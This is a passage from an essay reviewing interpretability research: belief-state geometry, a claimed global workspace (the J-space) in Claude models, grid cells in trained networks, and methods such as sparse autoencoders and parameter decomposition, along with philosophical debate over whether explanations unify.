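To test this, they fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the three probabilities. The resulting picture closely resembled the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. So the method doesn't find a fractal in just any set of activations, unlike the flexible alignment maps that matched algorithms to untrained networks.

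Mess3 is a fairly easy test, however. Its belief states differ in their next-token probabilities, which the transformer was trained to output, so we would expect a good predictor's final layer to contain similar information anyway. A third source is a harder test. It emits two random bits and then a third token that is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of the belief states. The distances between the predicted belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements, while differences in next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%.

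They got this fit only after combining the activations from all the layers, because no single layer contained the whole arrangement. This is consistent with the theory, which specifies what information a good predictor needs but not where a transformer should store it. However, combining layers also gives the linear map more inputs, which makes a good fit somewhat less surprising.

The prediction could still have failed, because a transformer can predict the third source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Rick Goldstein built one by hand that does this. Training therefore led to a linear representation that accuracy alone doesn't require. In another 2024 project, Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. We should expect this if the geometry comes from the data and not from the transformer's design.

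The theory predicted this shared mathematical structure in advance, but the experiments don't yet establish a shared mechanism. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the belief states or look for a circuit that updates them, so the transformer might calculate them in a way very different from the equation. It is also unclear how to apply the theory to ordinary language models. The sources in these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. Nobody knows the hidden states behind English text, and a belief state over all of them would need more dimensions than a model's activations have. A language model would have to compress it, and the theory as tested doesn't predict the shape of the compressed version.

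### Looking for a workspace in Claude

Global workspace theory is an influential account of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors for tasks such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and mostly without our awareness. We become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that a network of neurons with long-range connections could act as the workspace. They expect information to enter it in a sudden, all-or-nothing event they call ignition.

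In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They worked mainly with Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They studied function and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

They began with reportability. People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so the researchers looked for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

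$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would alter $h_{\text{final},t'}$, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step produces a ranking of tokens. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. It gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the J-space is the set of all combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

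Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

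These swaps change words that the model might say, so other representations of the same concept might matter just as much as the J-space. To check, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

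### One representation, many uses

If the J-space works like a workspace, a single change to its contents should affect many different operations. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in the J-space during prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. Many operations therefore use these directions, but not reliably. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, especially small numbers.

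The theory also implies that routine processing should not need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. It named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, and answered "Bonjour" when asked how to say hello. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

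The model must have used the swapped language as an input to a further step. Making the model more likely to output "French" would not by itself explain why it produced "Bonjour". The model doesn't need to output "French" to do that, just as it doesn't need to when it continues a Spanish passage.

Similarly, the heaviest ablation of the strongest J-space directions cut accuracy on the two-step prompts to nearly zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. However, which tasks need the J-space doesn't always match human intuitions about effort, and the researchers can't predict it in advance. They suggest defining "automatic" tasks in a language model as those that don't depend on the J-space. That would make it true by definition, rather than a prediction, that automatic tasks bypass the J-space.

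### The structure of the workspace

The experiments so far concern what the J-space does. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether it has the structure of a workspace, again mostly in Sonnet 4.5:

| Expected feature | Measurement | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| A separate stage of processing | Meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers | The lens may fail to read earlier layers |
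| Limited capacity | About 25 active directions, with under 10% of the variance | Many of them are related words for a single idea |
| Broadcast | The next MLP layer amplifies these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones | The lens selects directions that affect later outputs |
| Ignition | A mixture of two country names settles on one of them from about 38% of the way through | Other researchers have found sharp boundaries in the middle layers of models without looking for a workspace |

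To better estimate the J-space's capacity, the researchers gave the model lists of unrelated words. At any moment, the J-space held only about six of the words the model had already read, with one or two at any single layer.

The attention heads provide further evidence of broadcast. The researchers picked the 1% of heads in these layers that best copied J-space directions from one position to another. Ablating these heads made the model less able to report a concept the researchers had inserted into its activations, and its success rate fell from 54% to 9%. Ablating random heads didn't lower the rate. In ordinary text, ablating the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

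Some parts of the theory have no clear counterpart in the models. Gurnee and colleagues did not find self-contained modules that the workspace connects. A transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token, whereas the brain sustains information by circulating it in loops. Dehaene and Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), add that the J-space has no neurons of its own, because the same units carry everything outside it. They suggest that successive layers might partly substitute for the missing loops by acting as successive moments in time.

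### Did the neuroscience help?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also contributed to the commentary. He gives a reason to expect something like the J-space, and his argument doesn't draw on neuroscience. A model that solves a problem in several steps must store its intermediate results somewhere. If many circuits produce and use a concept, it is efficient to represent the concept the same way each time, just as programmers agree on a format for data that several programs share. Nanda thinks the paper provides strong evidence for this kind of working memory, but he doesn't judge the comparison with a global workspace. He says the hypothesis made useful predictions but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the fact.

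The best evidence that the theory adds more than terminology comes from tests neuroscientists designed for people. Dehaene and Naccache suggested several after reading a draft of the paper. In one, a person must deliberately avoid an answer that comes automatically, which is supposed to require conscious control. Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test by giving Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, then asking it either to name the country or to name a different one. When they ablated the direction for "France" in the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France but failed to avoid it about five times as often. Ablating it in the later part just made "France" less likely under both instructions.

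We wouldn't expect this contrast between naming and avoiding from an efficient store for intermediate results alone. Another test used sequences in which the first word determined the last. It was based on a form of conditioning that people seem to learn only when they are aware of it. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space harmed the model's predictions when distracting words separated the two words, but not when they were adjacent. The same researchers proposed the workspace and ran both tests, so independent replication would be valuable.

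Nanda's team partly replicated the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They found weak but positive effects on what the model reported, and had moderate success instructing it to hold something in mind. Experiments on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate answer. It is unclear whether Qwen used the intermediate answer at all, since "France" and "Paris" may have similar representations.

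Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims that "global workspace" could express. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects. They see signs of this but aren't convinced, because the lens would pick out influential directions even if each exerted its influence by a separate route. The strongest is that the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including a set of modules that all receive its contents. They point out that the paper doesn't demonstrate this structure, though they don't object to calling the J-space a workspace.

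Whether Claude and the brain share a mechanism depends on how coarsely we describe it. "Many processes read from one small store" describes both fairly well, and the swaps give causal evidence for it in Claude. "Long-range loops sustain a signal that all the modules receive" describes only the brain. The coarse description is still useful because it implies that altering the store should change reasoning without changing routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues also call the early layers "sensory" and the final layers "motor", but this shared vocabulary implies nothing about those layers that the measurements hadn't already shown.

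### Grid cells in trained networks

Grid cells are neurons that help mammals keep track of where they are. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the ground. Many neuroscientists think grid cells support path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that similar cells had developed in an artificial network trained to navigate. This seemed to explain why the brain has grid cells, since a network trained on the same task had developed the same solution.

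*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of this research, describes the units in that network as only somewhat grid-like. They appeared in a layer with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Critics worried that they resembled grid cells no more than smoothed random noise does. In another early study, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks on path integration and found grids, but these were often square.

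Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) that the result depended on design choices that have little to do with navigation. They trained networks with many combinations of settings and found that a network could learn to track position without developing grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended heavily on the output it was trained to produce. In the most successful models, this output was the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is most active at one location. The researchers gave these cells a difference-of-Gaussians profile, in which a ring of reduced activity surrounds the peak.

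If 5% of settings produce grid cells, a team that tries 30 independent settings has a 79% chance of finding at least one that does. Reporting only that network would provide little evidence about what navigation requires. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reproduced grid cells in navigating networks "under a proper setting of training parameters", and also found grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They concluded that grids are an effective way to represent information in general. If grids also appear without navigation, finding them in a navigating network is weaker evidence that navigation produced them.

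Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the criticised models, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids appear exactly when their earlier mathematical theory predicts them. On that theory, the ring around each simulated place cell favours patterns of one spacing. Waves with that spacing fit equally well in every direction. If the units' activity can't be negative, the best pattern combines three waves at 60 degrees to each other, which makes a hexagonal grid. Without the ring, no spacing stands out, so the theory doesn't predict grids.

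Both sides could be right about the networks. The theory connects a network's training target to the pattern inside it, and Schaeffer's team showed that changing the target can remove the pattern. To conclude that the brain has grid cells because it performs path integration, we would also need reason to think that the brain learns under the same conditions, including something equivalent to the ring.

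Path integration may still explain the more specific fact that grid cells in the brain come in groups, called modules, whose grids have the same spacing and orientation. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, training networks only to represent position efficiently produces hexagonal grids, but the grids don't align. Networks that also learn path integration produce a module of aligned grids. The review strongly endorses the view that efficient coding and path integration together are sufficient for grid cells. Alignment is better evidence for this view than hexagons are, because efficient coding alone doesn't produce it.

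The likeness would then be in mathematical structure. To show that the network and the brain also share a mechanism, researchers would have to show that the network's grid-like units track position. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells* (2023) reports that the networks it studied contained units resembling the brain's grid cells, but that a different kind of cell kept track of position.

### Does combining different kinds of explanation unify anything?

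Explanations of the mind and brain come in several kinds. A mechanistic explanation describes parts and what they do, a dynamical one gives equations for how a system changes over time, and a psychological one refers to states such as beliefs or awareness. Philosophers disagree about whether cognitive scientists gain anything by combining different kinds.

Some argue that a combination of explanations is itself a genuine explanation only if each part is mechanistic. If we join an account of how the eye responds to light with an account of how the visual cortex detects edges, we get a description of one larger mechanism. This unifies the two accounts without adding new kinds of entity. If we instead add a psychological description to a mechanistic one, we get two descriptions of the same system in different terms.

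One reply is that mixed combinations do lack this kind of unity but don't fail because of it. This unity is essential only if cognitive science aims to find a single fundamental structure responsible for cognition. Researchers with other aims may care more about how widely an explanation applies, or about its depth, which is roughly how many questions it can answer about what would happen under other conditions.

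On the strict view, belief-state geometry unifies nothing until someone finds the circuits that update the belief states. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a mechanistic explanation have a similar consequence, because they require a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. On the more permissive view, the theory is already a good explanation. Unlike a circuit diagram of one transformer, it can predict how the geometry would change if the training data changed, and it applies to recurrent networks as well as transformers.

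Wojtowicz and DeDeo's measure supports the permissive view, since it depends only on the probabilities that an explanation assigns to the evidence. If we find the predicted fractal in a transformer, the theory gives us more reason to expect it in a recurrent network trained on the same source, whereas two unconnected circuit diagrams would not. The theory therefore co-explains the two findings to some degree, even though it describes no mechanism. By the same standard, global workspace theory unifies findings about people and language models to the extent that results from one should change our expectations about the other. The test with France is a small example, because Dehaene and Naccache suggested it based on experiments on people.

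## Which methods look for mechanisms shared across tasks?

Several methods break a network, or one of its layers, into parts without starting from a particular task. They use one set of parts for every input, so the same part can turn up in two tasks that nobody had thought to compare. But their objectives mostly reward using few parts on each input rather than reusing parts across inputs. Parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights, offers the best prospect of distinguishing a shared mechanism from two copies of it, but the largest language model that anyone seems to have fully decomposed this way has only 67 million parameters.

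### One dictionary for every input

To train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations $x$, researchers minimise something like

$$\left\|x - \sum_i a_i d_i\right\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

averaged over many inputs, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the dictionary and $a_i$ is its activity. The first term is the error, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each active feature. The activities change from one input to the next, but the dictionary stays the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore credit sparse autoencoders with some co-explanatory power, since one dictionary has to account for all the activations in a layer. They still rate the method poorly on unification.

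The objective doesn't directly reward reuse. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for copied words, and a larger dictionary replaces it with two, one for copied words in prose and one for copied words in code. Each input still has one active copying feature, so the penalty stays the same. If the new features fit their own contexts slightly better, the error falls and training favours the split. Researchers call this feature splitting. The dictionary's limited size is the main constraint on it.

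*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde et al., 2024) replaces the count of active features with a description length. To see why this helps, suppose we give common features short names and rare features long ones. A feature active at 1 in 64 positions takes 6 bits to name. If we split it into two features, each active at 1 in 128 positions, naming either takes 7 bits. The split adds a bit each time either feature is active, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than that elsewhere.

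According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this change avoided unwanted splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the explanation unique. But they consider it an open question how to ensure that the features matter to the model's behaviour. Some features in ordinary sparse autoencoders affect the output so little that altering them would not make the model's predictions noticeably worse.

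Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether ordinary sparse autoencoders find a unique and complete list of basic features. By moving features between dictionaries of different sizes, they showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and found that features from large dictionaries were often combinations of features from a smaller one, so they weren't basic either. The paper suggests that researchers either look for such a list by other means or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

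So whether two tasks share a feature can depend on the size of the dictionary. For example, a small dictionary might have a cooking feature that is active in both French and Italian recipes, while a larger one has a separate feature for each. Someone who compared the active features in the larger dictionary would find nothing in common. Decomposing those features, as Leask and colleagues did, might recover the cooking feature.

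### Transcoders and crosscoders

Sparse autoencoders describe what a layer represents but not how the network computed it. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation because it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each feature reads one direction in the input and writes another to the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to several layers.

Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, look for features shared by several layers or models. Each feature has a single activation level but a separate direction for each layer or model. A crosscoder can therefore treat information that persists through five layers as one feature instead of five. When applied to two models, it can suggest which features they share. This is evidence about universality across models, but it doesn't show whether a model reuses those features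 across tasks.

Neither method's objective refers to tasks, so researchers usually look for shared mechanisms afterwards by drawing attribution graphs for prompts from different tasks. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt, and how strongly. If the same copying feature appears in the graphs for two tasks, it is a candidate for a shared mechanism.

But a collection of such graphs doesn't explain the whole network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attribution graph records how much one part influenced another, but not the function that connects them. We can't compute the model's output from the graph alone. The estimates of influence can also be wrong. For instance, one common method tends to underestimate influence that passes through an attention head when almost all of the head's attention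 is already on one token.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treated all the weights as one long list of numbers and split it into several lists of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to the original. A component can span any number of neurons, heads and layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons. If one component contains that fact, removing the component should affect only outputs that depend on it.

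Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), aims for a short description of the mechanisms that the network uses on each input. Training minimises three loss terms:

- Faithfulness: the squared difference between the sum of the components and the network's actual weights.
- Minimality: the difference between the network's output and the output of only the few components that seem to matter most on that input.
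- Simplicity: a penalty on active components that involve many directions or layers.

APD needs a lot of memory, and researchers have to guess in advance how many components each input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems with a method known as SPD. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Small auxiliary networks estimate the importance $g_c$ of each piece $c$ on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies the piece by

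$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{all layers}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{one layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c|^p$$

The two middle losses measure how much the output changes when the random shrinking applies to all layers at once or to one layer at a time. The last term pushes importances towards zero. Researchers choose the $\beta$s and $p$.

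### A shared step in a toy network

Both methods have worked on a tiny network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input has its own column of weights. Braun and colleagues recovered the five columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, although the recovered components were about 11% too small.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted a middle step that copies the two numbers unchanged. Every input uses this step, so it is a very simple shared mechanism. A good decomposition should have five pieces for the inputs and two for the copying step, because copying two numbers requires a matrix of rank two. APD failed on this network, but SPD found these seven pieces and left its other pieces close to zero. The five input pieces had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the true columns and were less than 1% too small.

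Another toy network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. APD split the network's output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD treated the matrix as a single rank-50 part that all the functions share. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD was right and that APD failed because of a poorly chosen number of active components. But when they set $\beta_3$ too high, SPD also split the matrix into about one piece per function. A bad setting could therefore lead a researcher to mistake a shared mechanism for 100 separate ones. In this case, the decomposition also reproduced the network's output less accurately, which was a warning sign.

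### Why a false split is hard to hide

Suppose tasks A and B both multiply a number by the same weight, which is 1. The correct decomposition has one component of 1 that is important in both tasks. To make the tasks look separate, we could invent a component for each. Each component must equal 1 to perform its task alone, so we need a third component of −1 to make all three sum to the original weight.

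Only the first component is supposed to matter on task A. But if we switch on the second one too, the weight becomes 2, and if we switch on the third one instead, it becomes 0. Either change alters the output, so the false split produces a high loss. Parameter decomposition therefore penalises separations that don't exist in the weights, although it gives no bonus for sharing.

Random shrinking may rarely produce the combinations that change the output most, so Bushnaq and colleagues developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for them. Its loss has five terms: one for these worst cases, one for random cases, one for importance, one for how often each piece is important, and a small one for any weights the pieces leave out.

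To test whether VPD splits features, Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times the usual number of pieces. The number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In both kinds of transcoder, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The researchers confirmed that the larger dictionaries mostly split existing features instead of finding new ones.

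However, the term for frequency creates some pressure against reuse. If a piece is fully important at $N$ positions in a batch and unimportant elsewhere, its contribution to this term is proportional to

$$N \log_2(1 + N)$$

For $N = 1{,}000$, this is about 9,967. Two pieces that were each important at 500 of those positions would contribute about 8,969 in total, 10% less. This incentive to split is the opposite of the one in *Interpretability as Compression*, where naming a feature takes more bits after it is split.

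Bushnaq and colleagues added the term because some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs. The term shouldn't split a single weight that two tasks share, since the false split would still change the output. But it could split a mechanism that reads different information in each task and writes the same thing. For example, if a network read people's names from one direction and variable names from another, then wrote both in the same way, VPD might report two pieces, and someone who only compared lists of important pieces would miss the shared output.

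### Taking apart a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all its weight matrices except the embedding and unembedding matrices. On average, 205 of the resulting pieces were important at each position, about 2% of those in use.

In the second layer's attention, two of the most widely used pieces work together to direct attention to recent tokens. One was important at 96.7% of positions and the other at 99.8%. Removing one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. The two pieces act across several heads, though most strongly in one. Counting shared heads could therefore be misleading, because a single mechanism may occupy parts of several heads.

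Bushnaq and colleagues also studied how the model closes brackets. After an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", the model gave the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces reduced this to 0.046 and shifted probability towards other closing marks, such as a round bracket. This suggests that the model has some machinery for closing brackets in general and some for choosing the angle bracket. Tasks that use different brackets could share the general part, but the researchers didn't test this.

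The same example shows how much an explanation of one prompt can leave out. With everything else off, 14 pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket, but the prediction failed completely when the researchers switched on the most damaging combination of other pieces. For the related prediction right after "u", a set chosen to withstand this kind of interference contained 162 pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues want explanations that remain valid when we combine them. Suppose that the pieces in set $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. Then the two sets together should still give the right output on both:

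$$f(x_1|S_1) \approx f(x_1|S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2|S_2) \approx f(x_2|S_1 \cup S_2)$$

Without this condition, we could invent a separate piece for each input, which would produce exactly the right output. Each explanation would look perfect, but together they would be a lookup table. It is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine. A search for a damaging combination had changed the output by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40.2 after 320, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

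Some of this fragility may be harmless, because the search can exploit random noise in parts that the model doesn't really use. A more practical problem for finding shared mechanisms is that each VPD piece belongs to a single matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that tend to be important at the same position in a text. The parts of an induction head may act at different positions, so this grouping could split a copying mechanism across several groups.

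### Larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues called their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" when they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the Alignment Forum. By September 2026, researchers had made some progress on parts of larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. They linked each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations, and trained the pieces to reproduce their own matrix's output instead of the whole model's.

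To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they asked a language model to pick the odd example out of five. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time with VPD, where 20% is no better than guessing. They also recovered much of the known circuit for completing names, including pieces that detect duplicates and pieces that perform induction.

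However, Cao and colleagues left out VPD's tests of removing pieces in different combinations because the tests had mixed or negative effects on their results. Those tests penalize false splits. Without them, the pieces may be easier to interpret but provide weaker evidence about whether two tasks share a mechanism.

### Shared or duplicated?

Suppose a model completes people's names in letters and variable names in computer code. In both tasks, attention brings the right name to the last position, and an MLP layer makes the model more likely to output it. In one version, the same MLP neurons do this in both tasks. In another, one group of neurons does it only in letters, and a second group does it only in code. The layer's inputs and outputs are identical in the two versions.

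| Method | If the copying step is shared | If it is duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the layer's output | One copying feature, or one for each context if the dictionary splits it | The same result |
| Crosscoder on the inputs and outputs of the layers | One copying feature, or one for each context | The same result |
| Transcoder for the layer | One feature that copies in both tasks, or one for each context | The same result |
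| Parameter decomposition | One set of pieces that is important in both tasks | Two sets, each important in one task |

The first three methods can't distinguish the two versions because they use only the layer's inputs and outputs, which are the same in both. A sparse autoencoder on the neurons inside the layer might distinguish them, but researchers would have to know to look there.

Ablating a feature doesn't necessarily show whether two tasks share a mechanism. If researchers remove the copying feature from the layer's output, performance drops on both letters and code completion, even if the layer has a separate copying mechanism for each, because later layers use that output either way. The result can then be mistaken for evidence of a shared mechanism. Removing the parts of the weights that are important for letters is more informative, because performance on code completion should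 drop only if the copying step is shared.

Parameter decomposition can still give the wrong answer. In the duplicated version, one rank-one piece could read a name and send it to both groups of neurons, making two mechanisms look like one. VPD's frequency term favours separating them, since each copy matters on fewer inputs. In the shared version, too strong a penalty on importance could wrongly split the one mechanism in two. Researchers would need to check that the result holds under different settings.

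If the two copies are in different layers, sparse autoencoders and transcoders that treat each layer separately could find each copy in its own layer. But a crosscoder or cross-layer transcoder might represent both as one feature, because its features can span several layers. That would make the description of the model shorter but hide the duplication.

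## Should interpretability aim for unification?

When two explanations explain each fact equally well, unification is a good reason to prefer the one that unifies more. But whether researchers should look for unification depends on how often trained networks reuse their parts, and on whether general understanding becomes useful soon enough to compete with simpler methods.

### Laws and catalogues

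Ayonrinde and Jaburi base part of their case on the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband's 1894 distinction between nomothetic sciences, such as physics, which look for general laws, and idiographic sciences, which describe particulars in ever more detail. People often classify biology as idiographic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that interpretability could get stuck in the idiographic approach. They compare researchers who count and label all the features in a model to a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact.

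They also claim that fields with laws to test have tended to progress faster, but they give no evidence. Their own examples suggest that the two approaches depend on each other. The Central Dogma, which they use to illustrate unification, comes from biology, which is supposed to be the cataloguing science. Darwin drew heavily on descriptions of species by naturalists who had no theory of evolution, and a catalogue of features is likewise a problem only if nobody later uses it.

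Unification also compresses findings, and it saves more bits as the number of behaviours grows. Suppose researchers have explained 100 behaviours, each involving five parts that take 30 bits apiece to describe. Separate accounts take 15,000 bits. If all the parts come from a library of 40, researchers can describe the library once in 1,200 bits, then use about 27 bits per behaviour to list its parts, for a total of about 3,900 bits. With fewer than ten behaviours, using the library would make the total description longer, so a field that has explained only a handful of behaviours may benefit little.

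The other hope is that explanations will carry over to new models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. He thinks researchers who rigorously understand small models might find recurring motifs that would make larger models easier to study. Finding a reusable part has had practical benefits in at least one case. According to Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.

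### Does unifying something explain it?

Kitcher thought that causal direction comes from the arguments that unify best. James Woodward, a philosopher who analyses explanation in terms of interventions, objected that unification can't determine causal direction, and Victor Gijsbers raised a similar objection in 2007. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate where Mars was last year from where it is now, with the same pattern of argument that predicts where it will be next year. The two calculations unify equally well, but Mars's present position doesn't explain its past one.

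Networks have the same asymmetry. If every input produces different activations in the last layer, a researcher could in principle work out the first layer's activations from the last layer's. One pattern of inference would then cover every input, but patching the last layer wouldn't change the first.

Gijsbers concluded that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. Accidental generalisations show why it isn't sufficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the statement that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, which implies that each member is bald but doesn't explain why. Unification isn't necessary either, because a good explanation can separate things we had treated as one. Yin and Steinhardt did this when they found that "in-context learning" covered two abilities that depend on different heads.

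These are objections to the theory that unification is what makes something an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi need only the weaker claim that unification is a sign that an account is true. Their framework already requires an account to be causal, so unification doesn't have to supply the direction of causation. Unification can be evidence of truth without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection.

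This reply also answers another of Woodward's objections, that on Kitcher's theory only the most unifying system of arguments explains anything. A correct account of one circuit would stop being an explanation once someone published a more unifying one. If unification is evidence, it comes in degrees, and the narrower account can still be a good explanation.

But the reply weakens the case for unification as a goal. If unification is only evidence, researchers should count it in an explanation's favor when they find it, but they have no reason to search for it unless shared mechanisms are common enough to make the search worthwhile. The argument from compression doesn't rely on unification being evidence, because a shorter account is easier to understand and use even if it is no more likely to be true.

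In *Unifying Scientific Theories*, Morrison (2000) argued that unification and explanation often have little to do with each other. She used case studies from physics and biology to show that the devices that unify theories aren't the ones that explain how or why things happen. Maxwell, for instance, unified electromagnetism and optics using a general mathematical method that doesn't require details of the underlying mechanism.

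Sparse autoencoders may be a comparable case in interpretability. They describe any layer of any model with the same kind of formula, but the formula doesn't reveal how a particular layer works.

However, Maxwell's theory also implied the existence of radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz later produced. We can have good reason to trust a unifying theory before anyone knows the mechanism. Morrison's argument is a good reason not to mistake a common formalism for a mechanistic explanation, but not to ignore a shared part that researchers can intervene on.

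### Is there one right way to divide up a network?

Pluralists doubt that a network has a single correct set of building blocks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the search for a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without having to regard any level as more real than the others. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one account, while another account explains the firing by a mechanism involving ion channels. Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide up a network similarly depends on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Feature splitting might then be less of a defect, because there might be no correct number of features to find.

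If pluralism about decompositions is right, two tasks could share a part under one decomposition but not under another. Claims of sharing still wouldn't be arbitrary, because researchers can test them by intervening on the part, however they found it. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions in a similar way, by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Pluralism rules out a single list of parts that serves every purpose, but unification across tasks doesn't require one.

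Williams and colleagues also point out that "feature" can refer either to something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, or to what that thing represents. Two tasks can share one without the other. For example, a network might represent France along one direction when translating and along a different direction when answering geography questions. Saying that both tasks "use the France feature" would then be correct about what is represented, but it would give no reason to expect that intervening on one direction would affect both tasks.

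### Interpretability judged by use

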